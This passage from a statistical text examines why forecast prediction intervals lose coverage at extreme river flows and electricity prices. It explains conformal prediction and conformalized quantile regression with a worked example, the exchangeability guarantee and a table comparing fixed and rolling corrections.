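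Sorting by outcome probably does not explain all of the lost coverage at the extremes, because its effect shrinks as forecasts improve. If a forecast explains 87% of the variance instead of a third, a perfect 90% interval still covers 83% of outcomes two standard deviations above the mean. An efficiency of 0.87 was typical of the French national forest. At that level of skill, sorting by outcome would cause a moderate loss of coverage at the extremes, and a much larger loss would point to a real fault. Sorting the benchmark's test days by simulated flow would show whether there is one.

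El Ouahabi and colleagues sorted their forecasts by the median of each forecast distribution, which makes the coverage figures given earlier easier to interpret. The local forests' intervals were somewhat too narrow throughout, but their coverage did not collapse at high flows.

The same caution applies to the electricity prices in the previous section. Agrawal and O'Sullivan fixed their thresholds of 150 and 200 pounds before looking at the test year, so they couldn't choose them to suit a result. The dilemma remains, though, because they still selected hours by the actual price. They could instead have measured coverage in hours when forecast demand minus forecast wind and solar power was at least 30 gigawatts. In 2023 and 2024, 40% of prices in those hours exceeded 150 pounds. This would test the forecasts in tight markets without selecting on the outcome.

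### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bases its adjustment on errors in held-out cases. The simplest version adds and subtracts a quantile of past absolute errors, which gives an interval of the same width every day. Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, starts from forecast quantiles and so keeps an interval that widens and narrows with the weather. It works with any learner, including a forest:

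1. Train the learner on one part of the archive and hold out $n$ other cases.
2. For each held-out case, compute how far the outcome fell outside the interval from $l$ to $h$: $E_i=\max(l_i-y_i,\;y_i-h_i)$. The value is negative if the outcome fell inside.
3. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, let $c$ be the $k$-th smallest of these values, with $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
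4. Issue the interval from $l-c$ to $h+c$ for each new case.

Suppose the held-out values for an 80% interval are −2.0, −1.5, −1.1, −0.8, −0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.4. Only six of the nine outcomes fell inside their intervals, the ones with negative values. Since $k=8$, $c$ is the eighth smallest value, 0.6, and a new interval from 4 to 10 widens to 3.4 to 10.6. If $c$ were negative, the interval would shrink.

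The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new value $E$ is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ possible ranks, so

$$P(l-c\le y\le h+c)=P(E\le c)\;\ge\;\frac{k}{n+1}\;\ge\;1-\alpha .$$

No assumption about the learner or the shape of the errors is needed. But the probability is an average over possible held-out samples, and the coverage from any one sample can be lower. For an 80% interval and independent cases, the standard deviation of the actual coverage is 12 percentage points if $n=9$, four if $n=100$ and about one if $n=1{,}000$.

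### What conformal prediction leaves uncorrected

Conformal prediction works well when intervals are too narrow because the learner trained on in-sample errors, provided that neither the base model nor the learner has seen the held-out cases. It doesn't help a river forecast correction if the held-out days, like the training days, used observed rain instead of forecast rain. The held-out errors then also leave out rain forecast error, so the adjusted interval is still too narrow for live forecasts.

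A change in the base model breaks exchangeability, and with it the guarantee. Recalculating $c$ from recent errors restores coverage after a delay, as a sliding window does. Agrawal and O'Sullivan compared both approaches on their LSTM network's 80% intervals for 2025, using separate corrections for the lower and upper ends:

| Interval | Coverage | Average width (£/MWh) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
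| Uncorrected | 77.8% | 23.0 | 39.5 |
| Fixed correction from July–December 2024 | 84.8% | 26.6 | 39.9 |
| Correction from the latest 60 days | 80.1% | 24.6 | 39.8 |

The fixed correction overshot the target because the errors of late 2024 did not represent those of 2025, while the rolling correction came close. Neither improved the interval score, so the gain in coverage did not make up for the extra width. Corrections can raise coverage more when the original intervals are worse. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite an electricity price study by Jensen and colleagues in which rolling corrections raised coverage from 52–72% to the 90% target.

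Failures on particular days remain because coverage is guaranteed only on average. In the example with 95% coverage on most days and 45% on the rest, overall coverage is already 90%, so $c$ is close to zero and the intervals barely change. A separate correction for each group fixes this if the forecaster can identify the groups in advance. There are seldom enough cases of rare weather to do this, because each group needs at least 9 held-out cases of its own for a finite 90% interval, 99 for a finite 99% interval, and many more for a stable one.

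Conformal prediction also cannot restore coverage among observed extremes, where even a perfect forecast has less than nominal coverage. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, an interval wide enough to cover 90% of the outcomes of 3 would be far too wide on all other days.
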